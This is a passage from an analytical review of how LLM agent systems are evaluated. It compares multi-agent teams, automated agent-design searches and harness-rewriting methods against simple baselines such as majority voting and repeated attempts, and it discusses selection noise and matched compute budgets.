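An ideal reader of the full context would therefore do at least as well as any reader of the messages. Real models fall short of this ideal and may need several passes to work out an answer that the context already determines. For example, when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, the team working in sequence beat the single agent.

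The task may matter more than the number of agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design with matched reasoning budgets. A team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than the single agent, in relative terms, on financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts. On a planning game where each step depends on the last, every team design did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. Kim and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that teams stop helping once the single agent scores above about 45%.

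Yang and Shi tested this rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. They used a team of three agents: a coordinator that spoke to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation. Of the 13 pairs of model and company that passed basic technical checks, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 and tied in one. In the main analysis, the average gap was 28 points. The rule predicted that the team would do better in the two cases where the single agent clearly scored below 45%, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without any token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

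But Yang and Shi report that this team had a serious design flaw. The coordinator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and only a quarter of its orders to change the database went through exactly as written. The one tie also became a 10-point win for the team when a different model played the customer. The results are strong evidence against this team, but a better-built one might do much better.

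### When the costlier agent is the right choice

A buyer who can spend more may reasonably object that equal budgets don't matter. In Simhadri's study, a vote over three runs on HotPotQA used about 306,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer, or about 31 cents at $1 per million tokens. A company that loses $50 on every wrong answer should be willing to pay that.

This argument supports the claim that an agent scores higher, but not that its design uses computation better or that a search method finds better designs. Even a rich buyer should want to know what else the same money could buy, and nobody should pay for LATS on HumanEval when warming is cheaper and more accurate. The buyer's case is strongest when simple methods have stopped improving. If ten votes and a hundred votes give the same score, a costlier design may be the only way to get more from the same model, and at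 that budget it also uses computation better.

### A control procedure

1. **Log all usage.** Record the tokens read and written in every call, including hidden reasoning and failed calls, along with money, time, actions and feedback. Check for text that the model never received. Ferreira and colleagues found that long debates had overflowed the models' input limits without any warning, and fixing this turned a 1.8-point deficit for debate into a tie.
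2. **Give voting and retries the same budget and feedback.** Use the same model and an equally good prompt, and test several budgets. If the new agent can run tests, let the retries run them too.
3. **Remove each loop in turn.** Run the agent without its critique, then without its revisions, then without its final vote. Repeat each test with the saved budget spent on extra plain attempts. The shorter version shows whether the loop helps at all, and the refilled version shows whether it helps more than simply trying again.
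4. **Test on held-out tasks.** Settle the agent and the baselines before the final test, then run each several times. The held-out tasks should match the breadth of the claim, so an agent meant for any website needs a test on websites its designers never used. Kapoor and colleagues found suitable held-out tasks, or at least plans for them, in only 8 of 33 agent benchmarks.

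## Do automatically designed agents beat a plain majority vote?

Automatically designed agents scored lower than a plain majority vote in the most direct test so far, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026). This held on new contest maths questions for agents chosen by two design searches and by a method that writes agents from scratch without learning from earlier ones. Each agent could make as many calls per question as the largest vote, so a tight limit on run-time compute doesn't explain the result. The main problem seems to be that the searches chose agents using scores too noisy to separate good agents from lucky ones.

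### The contest-maths test

The questions came from AIME, an American school contest with 30 questions a year, each with a whole-number answer. The searches used the 2024 questions to design and select agents, and the 2025 questions were held out for testing. Every agent used GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to answer the questions, with at most 10 calls per question. Each candidate agent answered the 2024 questions three times, so its score was based on 90 answers.

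The two searches were Meta Agent Search and ShinkaEvolve. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) introduced the latter as a general system for improving programs. The system keeps an archive of scored programs, divided into groups that evolve side by side. At each step it can pick a parent much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. A language model then edits the parent, rewrites it completely or combines it with another program.

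ShinkaEvolve is also designed to avoid wasted tests. If new code looks nearly identical to an earlier program, a model judges whether it is different enough to be worth running. The system tracks which of several language models writes the best improvements and calls that one more often. Every few generations, it summarises what has worked and adds the advice to later prompts.

On AIME, ShinkaEvolve's best agent made seven model calls. Three "experts" solved the problem in different ways, three sceptical reviewers each checked one solution, and an "editor-in-chief" wrote the final answer. If the editor failed, the agent took a majority vote. Lange and colleagues reported that this design clearly beat both single calls and majority voting. They also reported gains on the 2025 questions and with three other OpenAI models. They took these gains as evidence that the search had found a general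 strategy.

Gideoni and colleagues' third method, independent random sampling, is simpler. It repeatedly samples new agents from Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest validation score.

| Method | Model that designs the agents | Tests on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | GPT-4o | Up to 90, including repeats after debugging |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet | About 60 |
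| Independent random sampling | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 |
| Majority vote of 5 or 10 | None (written by hand) | No search |

On the 2025 questions, the winners of all three searches scored below majority vote. Each winner scored over 10 points lower than it had on the 2024 questions, while the majority votes dropped only about 5 points. The 2025 contest was probably harder, which would explain the majority votes' drop and perhaps half of the winners' drop.

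ShinkaEvolve showed no visible advantage over random sampling either. Gideoni and colleagues reran the winning agents ten times and found a 0.49 probability that ShinkaEvolve's agent would beat the randomly sampled one in a single run. This figure compares only two finished agents, and a fair comparison of the search methods would need several complete searches with each.

Bias against ShinkaEvolve is an unlikely explanation, because Sakana AI developed it, one of the three researchers works there, and another did part of the work as an intern there. Lange also helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs. Meta Agent Search may have been at a disadvantage because an older model designed its agents. The team tried Gemini 2.5 Pro instead, but the agents it designed often crashed because they tried to draw plots or run code.

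A vote over ten answers makes exactly ten calls, so all three methods could have proposed and chosen one, but none did. The vote used three more calls per question than ShinkaEvolve's seven-call agent, and a vote over seven answers would have been a closer match. The extra calls weren't an unfair advantage, though, because the search could also have used ten calls per question and selected a design that made worse use of them.

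### Why the winning score is too high

A search that tests many agents and keeps the highest scorer will usually overstate how good that agent is. To see by how much, suppose that a search tests 50 agents and that all of them have a true accuracy of 30%. If each score rests on 90 independent answers, its standard error is

$$e=\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{90}}\approx 0.048$$

or 4.8 points. The scores scatter around 30% in roughly a bell curve. The highest of *K* such scores lies on average κ standard errors above the true value, where

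$$\kappa_K=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,K\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{K-1}\,dz$$

and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For 50 agents, κ is about 2.25. The winner therefore appears to score about 41%, 11 points more than it deserves, although the search has improved nothing. With only five agents the excess would be 5.6 points, and with 90 it would be 11.9.

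Eleven points is an upper estimate, mainly because the questions are fixed. The formula treats every answer as an independent random draw, but all 50 agents answer the same 30 questions. An easy set raises every agent's score without giving any of them an advantage. Questions that the model almost always or almost never solves add almost no noise.

Gideoni and colleagues' own figures allow a rough correction. They found that a vote of five on the 2025 contest needs over 60 runs per question to bring the standard deviation of its score down to 0.5 points. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so with three runs it would be about 2.2 points. If 50 equally good agents varied as much as this vote, the highest-scoring one would look about 5 points better than it is. Agents that rely on one call per question would vary more, so for them the excess would be between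 5 and 11 points.

Real differences between agents also shrink the error. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, split the winner's lead into real quality and luck. If the agents' true accuracies have a standard deviation *s*, then the real share of the winner's lead over the average agent is

$$h^2=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

When the agents' true scores vary as much as the noise does (*s* = *e* = 4.8 points), the best of 50 agents appears to beat the average by about 15 points. Half of that lead is real, so the best agent's score is only 7.7 points too high.

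On AIME, the searches lost at least 5 points more than the votes did, which fits these estimates. Luck in the three runs explains at least part of the extra loss, because the winners also scored lower when Gideoni and colleagues reran them ten times on the same 2024 questions. Another part may arise because the winners really do suit those questions. For example, a prompt that recommends a certain trick will help if several of the 30 problems happen to need it.

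Hu and Tang measured the effect directly in a simpler kind of search. In each round, a small Qwen model wrote four new versions of its own instructions and adopted the best one if it beat the current version. At the end, they compared the final instructions' score on the questions used for selection with their accuracy on 600 held-out questions. The selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

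The excess can be much smaller than the simple formula's limit when the candidates tend to succeed and fail on the same items. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) studies software that chooses and tunes conventional machine-learning models. Across 58 datasets, picking the best of 80 models on the test data inflated accuracy by 0.27 points, compared with the formula's limit of 1.30. Agents built on a language model answer partly at random, so they probably share fewer errors than those models do.

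Search effort can therefore raise a reported score through choosing among many candidates as well as through extra calls. Choosing among candidates is worse for the user, because extra calls often produce more right answers, while a lucky validation score does not carry over to new questions.

Noise can also make a search discard the better design. It is unclear whether any of the three methods tested a ten-call vote, but suppose one did, and the vote was truly 3 points better than 49 rival designs that were all equally good. With a standard error of 4.8 points, the vote would score highest in only about 7% of searches. Even with a standard error of 2.2 points, it would score highest in only about 20%.

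### Testing the best candidates again

Running every agent many more times would fix most of this, but it would make the search far more expensive, since a single test of one agent typically costs $1 to $10. Gideoni and colleagues recommend an evaluation cascade, which gives every candidate a cheap test and then retests only the promising ones on more questions.

Suppose 50 agents first answer 90 questions each, and the best five then answer another 300 each. This takes 6,000 answers, while giving all 50 agents 300 questions would take 15,000. If the final choice depends only on the new answers, the winner's excess is about 3 points instead of 11, by the same formula as before.

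The second round needs a way to compare agents whose scores vary from run to run. The usual measure is the probability of improvement, the chance that one run of agent A beats one run of agent B:

$$P(A>B)=\Pr(a>b)+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(a=b)$$

Here *a* and *b* are the two agents' scores, and a tie counts as half a win. The measure ignores how large each win is. If A solves 9, 10 and 11 problems in three runs and B solves 9, 9 and 13, then A wins 56% of the pairings even though B has the higher average.

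A search has to compare an agent with many rivals at once, so Gideoni and colleagues extended this to a "probability of dominance", the chance that one run of an agent beats a run of every rival, with ties split evenly. They estimate it by repeatedly drawing one past score for each agent and counting how often each agent scores highest. Each of 50 equally good agents has a probability of dominance of 2%, so a low value is normal and has to be judged against the other agents' values.

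With the cascade and this measure, random sampling picked a better agent that also held up on the 2025 questions. Its probability of beating the ten-call vote was 49.5%. The better testing procedure therefore closed the gap to a plain vote but gave no advantage over it, even though the search wrote dozens of agents and tested each on at least 90 answers.

Retesting doesn't always help a search find something better. Hu and Tang tried a rule that chose a new instruction using one half of the selection questions and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. Over complete runs, this did no better on held-out questions than adopting whatever scored highest, possibly because splitting the questions leaves fewer for each decision. More selection questions did improve the final instructions on a question-classification task, but not on GSM8K. Retesting on fresh questions is more dependable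 for correcting the reported gain. With 64 fresh questions, the average error disappeared, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Results are more encouraging when the retests reuse earlier answers. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, ran ShinkaEvolve and a similar system on four benchmarks, including HotpotQA and DROP. They tested the first few agents on all 300 search questions and later agents on only 60. These 60 were mostly the same for every later agent, and were chosen because earlier agents had sometimes passed and sometimes failed them. After the search, they held a knockout among the leading agents, running them on the questions they had skipped. In most settings, this method found better agents than testing every agent on every question, with about half as many runs.

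Testing every agent on the same questions matters here because no agent can then score higher by drawing easier ones. In a replay of earlier searches, Luo and colleagues compared pairs of agents whose full scores were within 3 points of each other. They ranked 73% of these pairs correctly when all agents answered the same 60 informative questions, and 63% when each agent answered its own 60 random questions. Guessing would rank half of them correctly.

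### Elaborate searches against simple ones

Gideoni and colleagues found much the same pattern outside agent design. On nine problems of finding better mathematical bounds, they gave each method $20 and compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple baselines. One was independent sampling, and the other showed the model a few randomly chosen programs that had run successfully in the previous round. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second baseline did so on six. Rewriting one problem by hand helped more than any choice of search method. With the new formulation, every method improved the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482, while Google's AlphaEvolve had earlier improved it only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The second baseline also matched or beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions, each limited to 24 hours.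 Independent sampling did so in only three, so some memory of earlier attempts seems to help there.

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, partly dispute the mathematical results because these baselines don't consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. But their own method is nearly as simple. It keeps the best program so far, asks a model for hundreds of edits to it, and replaces the program if an edit is at least as good. This method set a record among published methods for packing 26 circles into a square, though the improvement appears only in the eighth decimal place. It also beat AlphaEvolve on a second problem and fell short on a third.

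The two teams agree that the elaborate parts of these systems are often unnecessary, and *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) supports them. With a fixed number of attempts, adding the components of OpenEvolve, an open-source search system, did not consistently improve results, and the complete system did worse than versions with those components removed.

But simple searches can need many more attempts. Lange and colleagues found that always editing the best program worked well at first on circle packing but then stalled, and ShinkaEvolve's way of choosing which programs to edit overtook it within 150 attempts. Beck and colleagues reached their record after about 7,000 attempts. The number of attempts hardly matters in circle packing because checking each one costs almost nothing. In agent design, 7,000 tests at $1 to $10 each would cost $7,000 to $70,000.

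There is also evidence that agent searches do learn from their scores. When Luo and colleagues withheld all scores during the search, the new agents stayed fairly weak and improved little. Careful testing afterwards recovered some strong candidates that the search would otherwise have missed. However, ShinkaEvolve only tied with random sampling on AIME. This may be because Gemini 2.5 Pro already wrote good agents for contest maths at the first try, leaving little for feedback to improve. It is also possible that ShinkaEvolve found better agents but 90 answers from each were too few to identify them.

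### Stronger models and other tasks

The AIME test favoured voting in several ways. Whole-number answers are easy to compare, and wrong ones tend to differ from one another. The agents were sequences of model calls and apparently couldn't run code, although running code was one of the more useful steps AFlow found. The limit of ten calls also left little room for designs that keep improving after a vote's accuracy has levelled off. And GPT-4.1-nano is a small model that may be bad at reviewing its own solutions, and such self-review was a central part of ShinkaEvolve's agent.

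Nobody appears to have repeated the AIME experiment exactly. In the closest independent test, Jwalapuram and colleagues ran Meta Agent Search and AFlow with stronger models and harder tasks. The table gives their results for GPT-5, in percent.

| Benchmark | One call | Vote of five | AFlow | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 87.1 | 87.4 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (maths) | 29.9 | 33.9 | 32.7 | 34.6 |
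| SWE-bench Lite (software bugs) | 43.9 | 57.1 | 39.1 | 27.2 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 83.3 | 83.9 | 75.8 | 67.6 |
| Share-price task | 48.5 | 57.0 | 56.9 | 20.2 |

The searched agents beat the majority vote in only one of the ten comparisons, by 0.7 points, and they often did worse than a single call. They also usually cost more than the vote. On GPQA Diamond, the vote cost $46, AFlow $275 and Meta Agent Search $832, including the cost of the search.

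These results probably make the searches look somewhat worse than they are. The voting scores are the best from several sets of runs, while the searched agents' scores are averages. To save money, the team also cut Meta Agent Search from 30 iterations to 5 to 15 on every benchmark except GPQA Diamond. The vote's 13-point gain on SWE-bench Lite is also hard to interpret, because software patches rarely match exactly.

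Selection noise was probably severe as well. The searches chose their agents using 32 validation questions, or 16 for the share-price task. At 85% accuracy, a score on 32 questions has a binomial standard error of 6.3 points. In several runs of Meta Agent Search on GPQA Diamond, validation accuracy peaked early and then fell, and Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute this pattern to lucky iterations rather than steady progress. Careful retesting might have improved some of these searches, as it did on AIME.

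Of 14 final workflows that AFlow produced with three models, seven ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. Four of those seven scored below the five-sample majority vote, which is about what one would expect from a vote with fewer samples. This suggests that AFlow had used its design budget to rediscover a smaller version of the baseline.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a wider audit, found more mixed results across nine studies of multi-agent systems, some designed by automated search and others by hand. In 123 comparisons, the system beat a single call and the study also reported a repeated-sampling baseline. The gain disappeared against that baseline in 53 of these comparisons. The system stayed ahead in the other 70, though in some of them it may have used more computation than the baseline. On average, the systems in the audit scored about 4 points below baselines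 that used repeated sampling or a matched budget.

Some hand-made designs have beaten a majority vote at similar cost, such as the mixture of agents that Wunderlich and colleagues tested. Search can also improve an agent without giving it more calls. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that evolving a single agent raised its success rate by 9.7 points. Evolving a whole team with the same total number of calls raised the success rate by 11.2 points, but the difference between the two gains is well within chance (*p* = 0.80). Even with two to three times as much computation during the search, the team only tied with the single agent, at 73.9%.

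## Does rewriting a coding agent beat letting it try the task again?

Rewriting a coding agent has not beaten repeated attempts on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks on which the best-known rewriting systems report their results. In the most direct comparison, a rewritten harness did about two points better than the original on the tasks used to design it, and no better on new ones. Rewriting did win on long, unfamiliar games, where each agent changed its harness for one game at a time. But those experiments gave the agents equal numbers of actions or hours, so the winners may have used more computation.

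### Three systems that rewrite harnesses

In Meta-Harness, the designer edits a single Python program that contains the prompts, retrieval, memory and control flow. Testing one candidate can produce up to 10 million tokens of run records. In a text-classification search, Lee and colleagues found that the best harness scored 56.7% when the designer could read these records and 41.3% when it had only code and scores.

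On Terminal-Bench 2, the search started from two hand-built harnesses. With Claude Opus 4.6, the harness it found scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the better of those two. The gain is one or two tasks out of 89. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores were 37.6% and 33.7%.

Agentic Harness Engineering splits the harness into many files. Before the designer agent edits them, another agent reads the run records and reports why each task passed or failed. The designer must predict which tasks each edit will fix and which it might break, and the system undoes edits that don't work. About a third of the predicted fixes came true, five times the rate for random guesses, but the designer foresaw only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke. Lin and colleagues report that ten rounds of this process raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

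*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEVO, a system whose meta-agent edits the search procedure that writes the agents, using a history of candidates, scores, failures and costs. With Gemini 3 Flash running the agents, AEVO raised the score on Terminal-Bench from 28.6% to 53.8%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, the score rose from 21.8% to 47.0%. The best of five rival searches reached 44.3% on Terminal-Bench and 36.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

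Each AEVO round cost about three times as much as a rival's. The finished agents may also cost more to run. In a published example from ARC-AGI-2, the meta-agent's first edits added repeated sampling with local scoring, and a later edit let agents refine for longer before submitting an answer. The starting score of 21.8% came from a single attempt.

All three teams have some evidence beyond a higher score on one benchmark. Lee and colleagues found harnesses for text classification and maths that also did better on held-out questions. Their text classification harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-made method, and added less than a quarter as much text to the prompt. Lin and colleagues moved their Terminal-Bench harness to SWE-bench Verified, where it used 12% fewer tokens than the starting harness but raised the score only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks out of 500.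 It also raised the scores of five other model settings by 2.3 to 10.1 points, but on the same 89 tasks that the search had used. AEVO's advantage over rival searches is evidence about its search method, but doesn't show whether rewriting beats a retry.

### The same number of attempts for everyone

Wang and colleagues wrote *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* because of two gaps in this evidence. None of the three papers had compared rewriting with repeated attempts on the same budget, and all three had searched for a harness and reported its scores on the same benchmark. Lee and colleagues had already defended using one benchmark for both. They treated Terminal-Bench as a discovery problem, in which the goal is to find a harness that does well on a hard public benchmark, and argued that 89 expensive tasks were too few to split. They also checked the harness for text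 copied from specific tasks.

Wang and colleagues gave four methods a budget of five rounds each:

- **Independent attempts:** the unchanged agent tries each task five times, and a test or the model itself picks one attempt.
- **Refinement:** the unchanged agent tries five times in a row, reading a summary of its previous attempt each time.
- **Shared rewriting:** a meta-agent revises one harness for all the tasks after each round.
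- **Per-task rewriting:** a meta-agent revises a separate harness for each task after each attempt.

All four started with the same minimal harness, whose only tool ran shell commands. Shared rewriting used Agentic Harness Engineering, with one attempt per task in each round. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which fixes 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2. The table shows percentages averaged over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with two runs of each experiment.

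| Method | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | |
| Independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Shared rewriting | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Per-task rewriting | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, shared rewriting did slightly worse than leaving the agent unchanged. GPT-5.4 fell the most, from 75.3% to 69.7%. The meta-agent had to rely on its own judgement, and the method kept the last harness because it had no scores to choose the best one. Per-task rewriting did much better and was the best method for Claude Opus 4.6, at 76.0%. On average, per-task rewriting scored half a point lower than independent attempts, a difference too small to be meaningful.

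When tests were available, every method could use information about which attempts had passed. Refinement solved the most tasks at least once, followed closely by per-task rewriting. Shared rewriting came last, mainly because of its results with GPT-5.4 mini. With that model, five rounds of shared rewriting solved 64.6% of tasks at least once, while five attempts with the unchanged harness solved 74.1%. With GPT-5.4, shared rewriting solved 89.3%, compared with 87.1% for the unchanged harness.

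These budgets count attempts but not the compute used to edit the harness. Wang and colleagues say that editing takes little compute compared with running the agent. On Terminal-Bench, leaving it out favours rewriting, so it can't explain why rewriting did worse.

### The first-attempt test

A harness is a reusable program, so a better one should help the agent on its first attempt at a task. If a new harness improves only the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts, the user could probably have got the same result by running the old harness five times. Wang and colleagues use this reasoning to separate better design from repeated tries.

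In the pass@1 column, the 82.0% for independent attempts is a best-of-five score, identical to their pass@5, because a successful attempt is chosen using the tests whenever there is one. Refinement and per-task rewriting also use test results from earlier attempts at the same task. The cleanest comparison is between one attempt with the starting harness, which scored 67.6%, and one with the shared rewritten harness, which scored 69.7%, a gain of 2.1 points. Counting any success over the five rounds gave 79.0%, so most of the apparent gain came from having several attempts to choose from.

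Even the 2.1 points may be luck. In two separate experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% and 56.9% with the unchanged harness, a difference of 2.5 points. Choosing the best of several harnesses on the same tasks also tends to inflate the winner's score, as it did in the contest-maths searches.

The result on new tasks is more informative. Wang and colleagues ran shared rewriting on 45 tasks, chose a harness using another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score stayed at 63.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 63.3% to 64.5%, GPT-5.4 stayed at 72.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 54.4% to 53.0%.

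A harness that retries inside a single attempt can pass the first-attempt test without a better design, because the test doesn't measure what happens within an attempt. A harness can also fail the test and still be useful. If it makes the agent try a wider range of approaches, the agent might solve more tasks in five attempts even if the average attempt is no better. On average, shared rewriting improved neither the average attempt nor the number of tasks solved in five, but its small lead in pass@5 with GPT-5.4 could reflect a wider range of approaches.

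The edits help explain the weak results. In shared rewriting, the meta-agent usually began by adding general advice to the prompt, such as producing a first version of the output early. When that stopped helping, it wrote code to enforce the advice. Per-task rewriting mostly saved facts about the specific task. For one task, the meta-agent recorded which version of the Coq proof checker to install, and for another, that the agent must tokenize two fields of a dataset separately. Such notes can make the next attempt at the same task succeed, much as refinement does, but they are useless for other tasks. The same group of hard tasks remained unsolved whatever the meta-agent changed.

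### How far the Terminal-Bench result reaches

Independent attempts scored 82.0% with tests and 72.3% without them. The higher figure depends on the benchmark's own hidden tests, which users rarely have. A rewritten harness needs tests only while the meta-agent is designing it, so for a user without tests, the relevant comparison is between one attempt with the rewritten harness (69.7%) and five attempts judged by the model (72.3%). The five attempts score higher, but they take about five times as much computation on every task. A harness that added even three or four points on new tasks could therefore be the better choice.

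The held-out experiment is too small to rule out such a gain. Each model attempted each of the 34 tasks twice. Two of the Claude and GPT models changed score, one up and one down, each by about one attempt in 68. If all the attempts were independent, the average change over the three models would have a standard error of about 4.8 points. The real error is probably smaller, because the agents always pass or always fail many of the tasks, but the experiment could easily have missed a true gain of four points. The 10 validation tasks were also a poor basis for choosing a harness, because a single task changed the score by 10 points.

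Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller search than the system's designers, Lin and colleagues. Their five rounds with one attempt per task come to 445 attempts on the full benchmark, while Lin and colleagues ran ten rounds with at least two attempts per task, or at least 1,780 attempts. Wang and colleagues also switched off the "explore agent", which looks for useful material outside the benchmark. They considered it a way to import harnesses already tuned to Terminal-Bench, while Lin and colleagues describe it as a source of a few reusable skills. The experiment therefore tested a reduced version of one system, and it didn't test Meta-Harness or AEVO.

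Wang and colleagues doubled the budget to ten rounds for Claude Opus 4.6, the model on which rewriting had worked best, but the results changed little. With tests, the rewritten shared harness scored 73.6% on one attempt, 5.1 points above the starting harness. On the 34 held-out tasks, it scored 63.0%, slightly below the original 63.3%. The extra rounds seem to have fitted the harness more closely to the tasks it was designed on. Per-task rewriting solved 94.4% of the tasks at least once, compared with 93.1% for refinement and 88.7% for independent attempts. Wang and colleagues regard the gap between the best methods as ordinary variation between runs.

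### Where rewriting won

Wang and colleagues suspected that Terminal-Bench leaves little room to improve a harness. A shell and a short prompt are enough for most tasks the model can solve, and the remaining failures may come from the model itself. They therefore compared refinement with per-task rewriting on games that are hard for current models and give detailed feedback, this time starting from well-developed harnesses.

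The first set was ARC-AGI-3, whose 25 public games have no instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and even the goal by acting and watching the screen. Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. The score for each level is the ratio of human actions to agent actions, squared, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%.

Wang and colleagues started with a version of the VISTA harness, a system for visual games, with its memory removed. The table shows the results after they restored the memory, and then after they also let the agent write its own skills, tools and hooks (rules that run automatically when certain events occur).

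| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8, score | GPT-5.6 Terra, score | Claude Opus 4.8, levels won | GPT-5.6 Terra, levels won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Memory | 59.3 | 25.9 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| The full harness | 77.5 | 38.2 | 6.2 | 4.8 |

With the full harness open to changes, Claude scored higher than with the fixed harness in 19 of the 25 games and lower in four. GPT-5.6 Terra scored higher in 18 and lower in six. Improvement across so many games is unlikely to be luck. The games have 7.3 levels on average. The number of levels won rose less than the score because part of the benefit came from solving levels in fewer moves. For GPT-5.6 Terra, most of the extra levels came from memory, and the tools mainly saved moves.

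With Claude, the agents wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them 132 times. With GPT-5.6 Terra, they wrote about 20 and ran them 197 times. One game required matching small symbols. With memory alone, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the symbols' size and used over 1,300 actions on the second level, trying one combination after another. With the full harness, it wrote a program that read each symbol's pixels and compared symbols under rotation and reflection. It solved that level in 32 actions and the whole game in 256.

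In a puzzle about rotating rings of tiles, Claude wrote a search program that found short sequences of moves. With it, Claude finished the last level in 20 actions, compared with 133 when it could change only its memory. In a maze with moving objects, Claude wrote planners that predicted where the objects would be. A retry with the same harness would probably not add any of these abilities, since the agent would still misread the symbols or have to plan its moves without a program.

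This is good evidence that tools can beat repeated attempts, but weaker evidence for self-rewriting itself. According to Wang and colleagues, the harness with memory alone gave the agent no way to analyse pixels with a program. The full version therefore let the agent run code on the game's pictures. A fixed harness with a general code tool might have produced much of the same gain, so it would be a useful control.

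The second set was five EdgeBench games, such as exploring a dungeon or managing a theme park, in which the agent writes a program that plays for it. The starting harnesses were the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex. A meta-agent reviewed the harness after every three submissions or two hours, and the final score was the best one reached in 12 hours. Rewriting the harness raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

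These gains are less certain. Rewriting scored higher in seven of the ten pairings of model and game, and the theme park game alone accounted for over two-thirds of GPT-5.4's average gain. Rewriting mainly changed the agent's memory, and the meta-agent helped mostly by spotting failures and breaking the agent out of repetitive loops. The benefit also took time to appear. After two hours, GPT-5.4 averaged 32.8 with rewriting and 41.0 without it, and the two averages were about equal after four hours.

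In both sets of games, the winning method rewrote the harness separately for each game. Wang and colleagues didn't test a shared harness on these games, so the results don't show that a search can produce one harness that works better on new tasks.

### Did the winners use more tokens?

Wang and colleagues don't report token counts for the games, so we can't tell whether rewriting used more computation. On ARC-AGI-3, each agent could take up to 2,000 actions in a game, but thinking, writing tools and running them didn't count. An agent could therefore plan at length without reaching the limit, and doing so could raise its efficiency score. However, the better agents also finished some games far sooner, which would have reduced token use. The EdgeBench comparison is somewhat fairer because the 12 hours included time spent revising the harness while the agent was idle, though token use could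 still differ over the same number of hours.

In *BOXBOX*, a later experiment that recorded the cost, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to speed up real software projects. They tested adaptations of both of Wang and colleagues' rewriting methods and their own system, BoxBox, in which the agent decides when to pause and rewrite its harness, then resumes the task where it left off. Every run lasted four hours and used GPT-5.6 Luna, with three runs on each of 50 held-out projects.

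| Method | Average speed-up | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed harness | 1.44× | $23.22 |
| Shared rewriting | 1.28× | $24.56 |
| Per-task rewriting | 1.54× | $12.98 |
| BoxBox | 1.70× | $16.43 |

A shared harness again failed to help on new tasks, and this time it made results worse. Both methods that adapted the harness to one project produced faster software for less money, so extra spending can't explain their advantage. This makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that the gains in the games were real too.

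The experiment has its own gap, because Tan and colleagues didn't include a fixed harness that restarts from scratch several times. Per-task rewriting makes separate attempts, and starting fresh each time can save money by keeping the conversation short. It might also help an agent abandon a bad approach. BoxBox keeps its working context when it changes the harness, so fresh starts are less likely to explain its lead.

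### Later tests of where the gains come from

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, applied something close to the first-attempt test to Meta-Harness, with up to 128 attempts per task. Rewriting often raised the first-attempt score. On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges from case descriptions, the rewritten harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's success rate on one attempt by 25.1 points. But after 64 attempts, the original harness had solved 53% of the cases at least once and the rewritten one 56%. Rewriting had mainly made the model more reliable on cases it could already solve sometimes. This is valuable to users who can't recognise a correct answer, but adds little for those who can easily check 64 attempts.

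Retrying did not fix some failures. The answer to one HotpotQA question depended on an article about a film producer. The original harness repeated the question as its second search query and never found the article in 128 attempts. The rewritten harness searched for the name it had just found, retrieved the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. Two rewritten harnesses solved 88.9% and 92.1% of the hard tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone apps, at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 82.5% for the original. Rewriting seems most useful when the old harness keeps the model from information it needs. But across all the hard HotpotQA questions, Kim and colleagues found that rewriting barely increased the share solved at least once.

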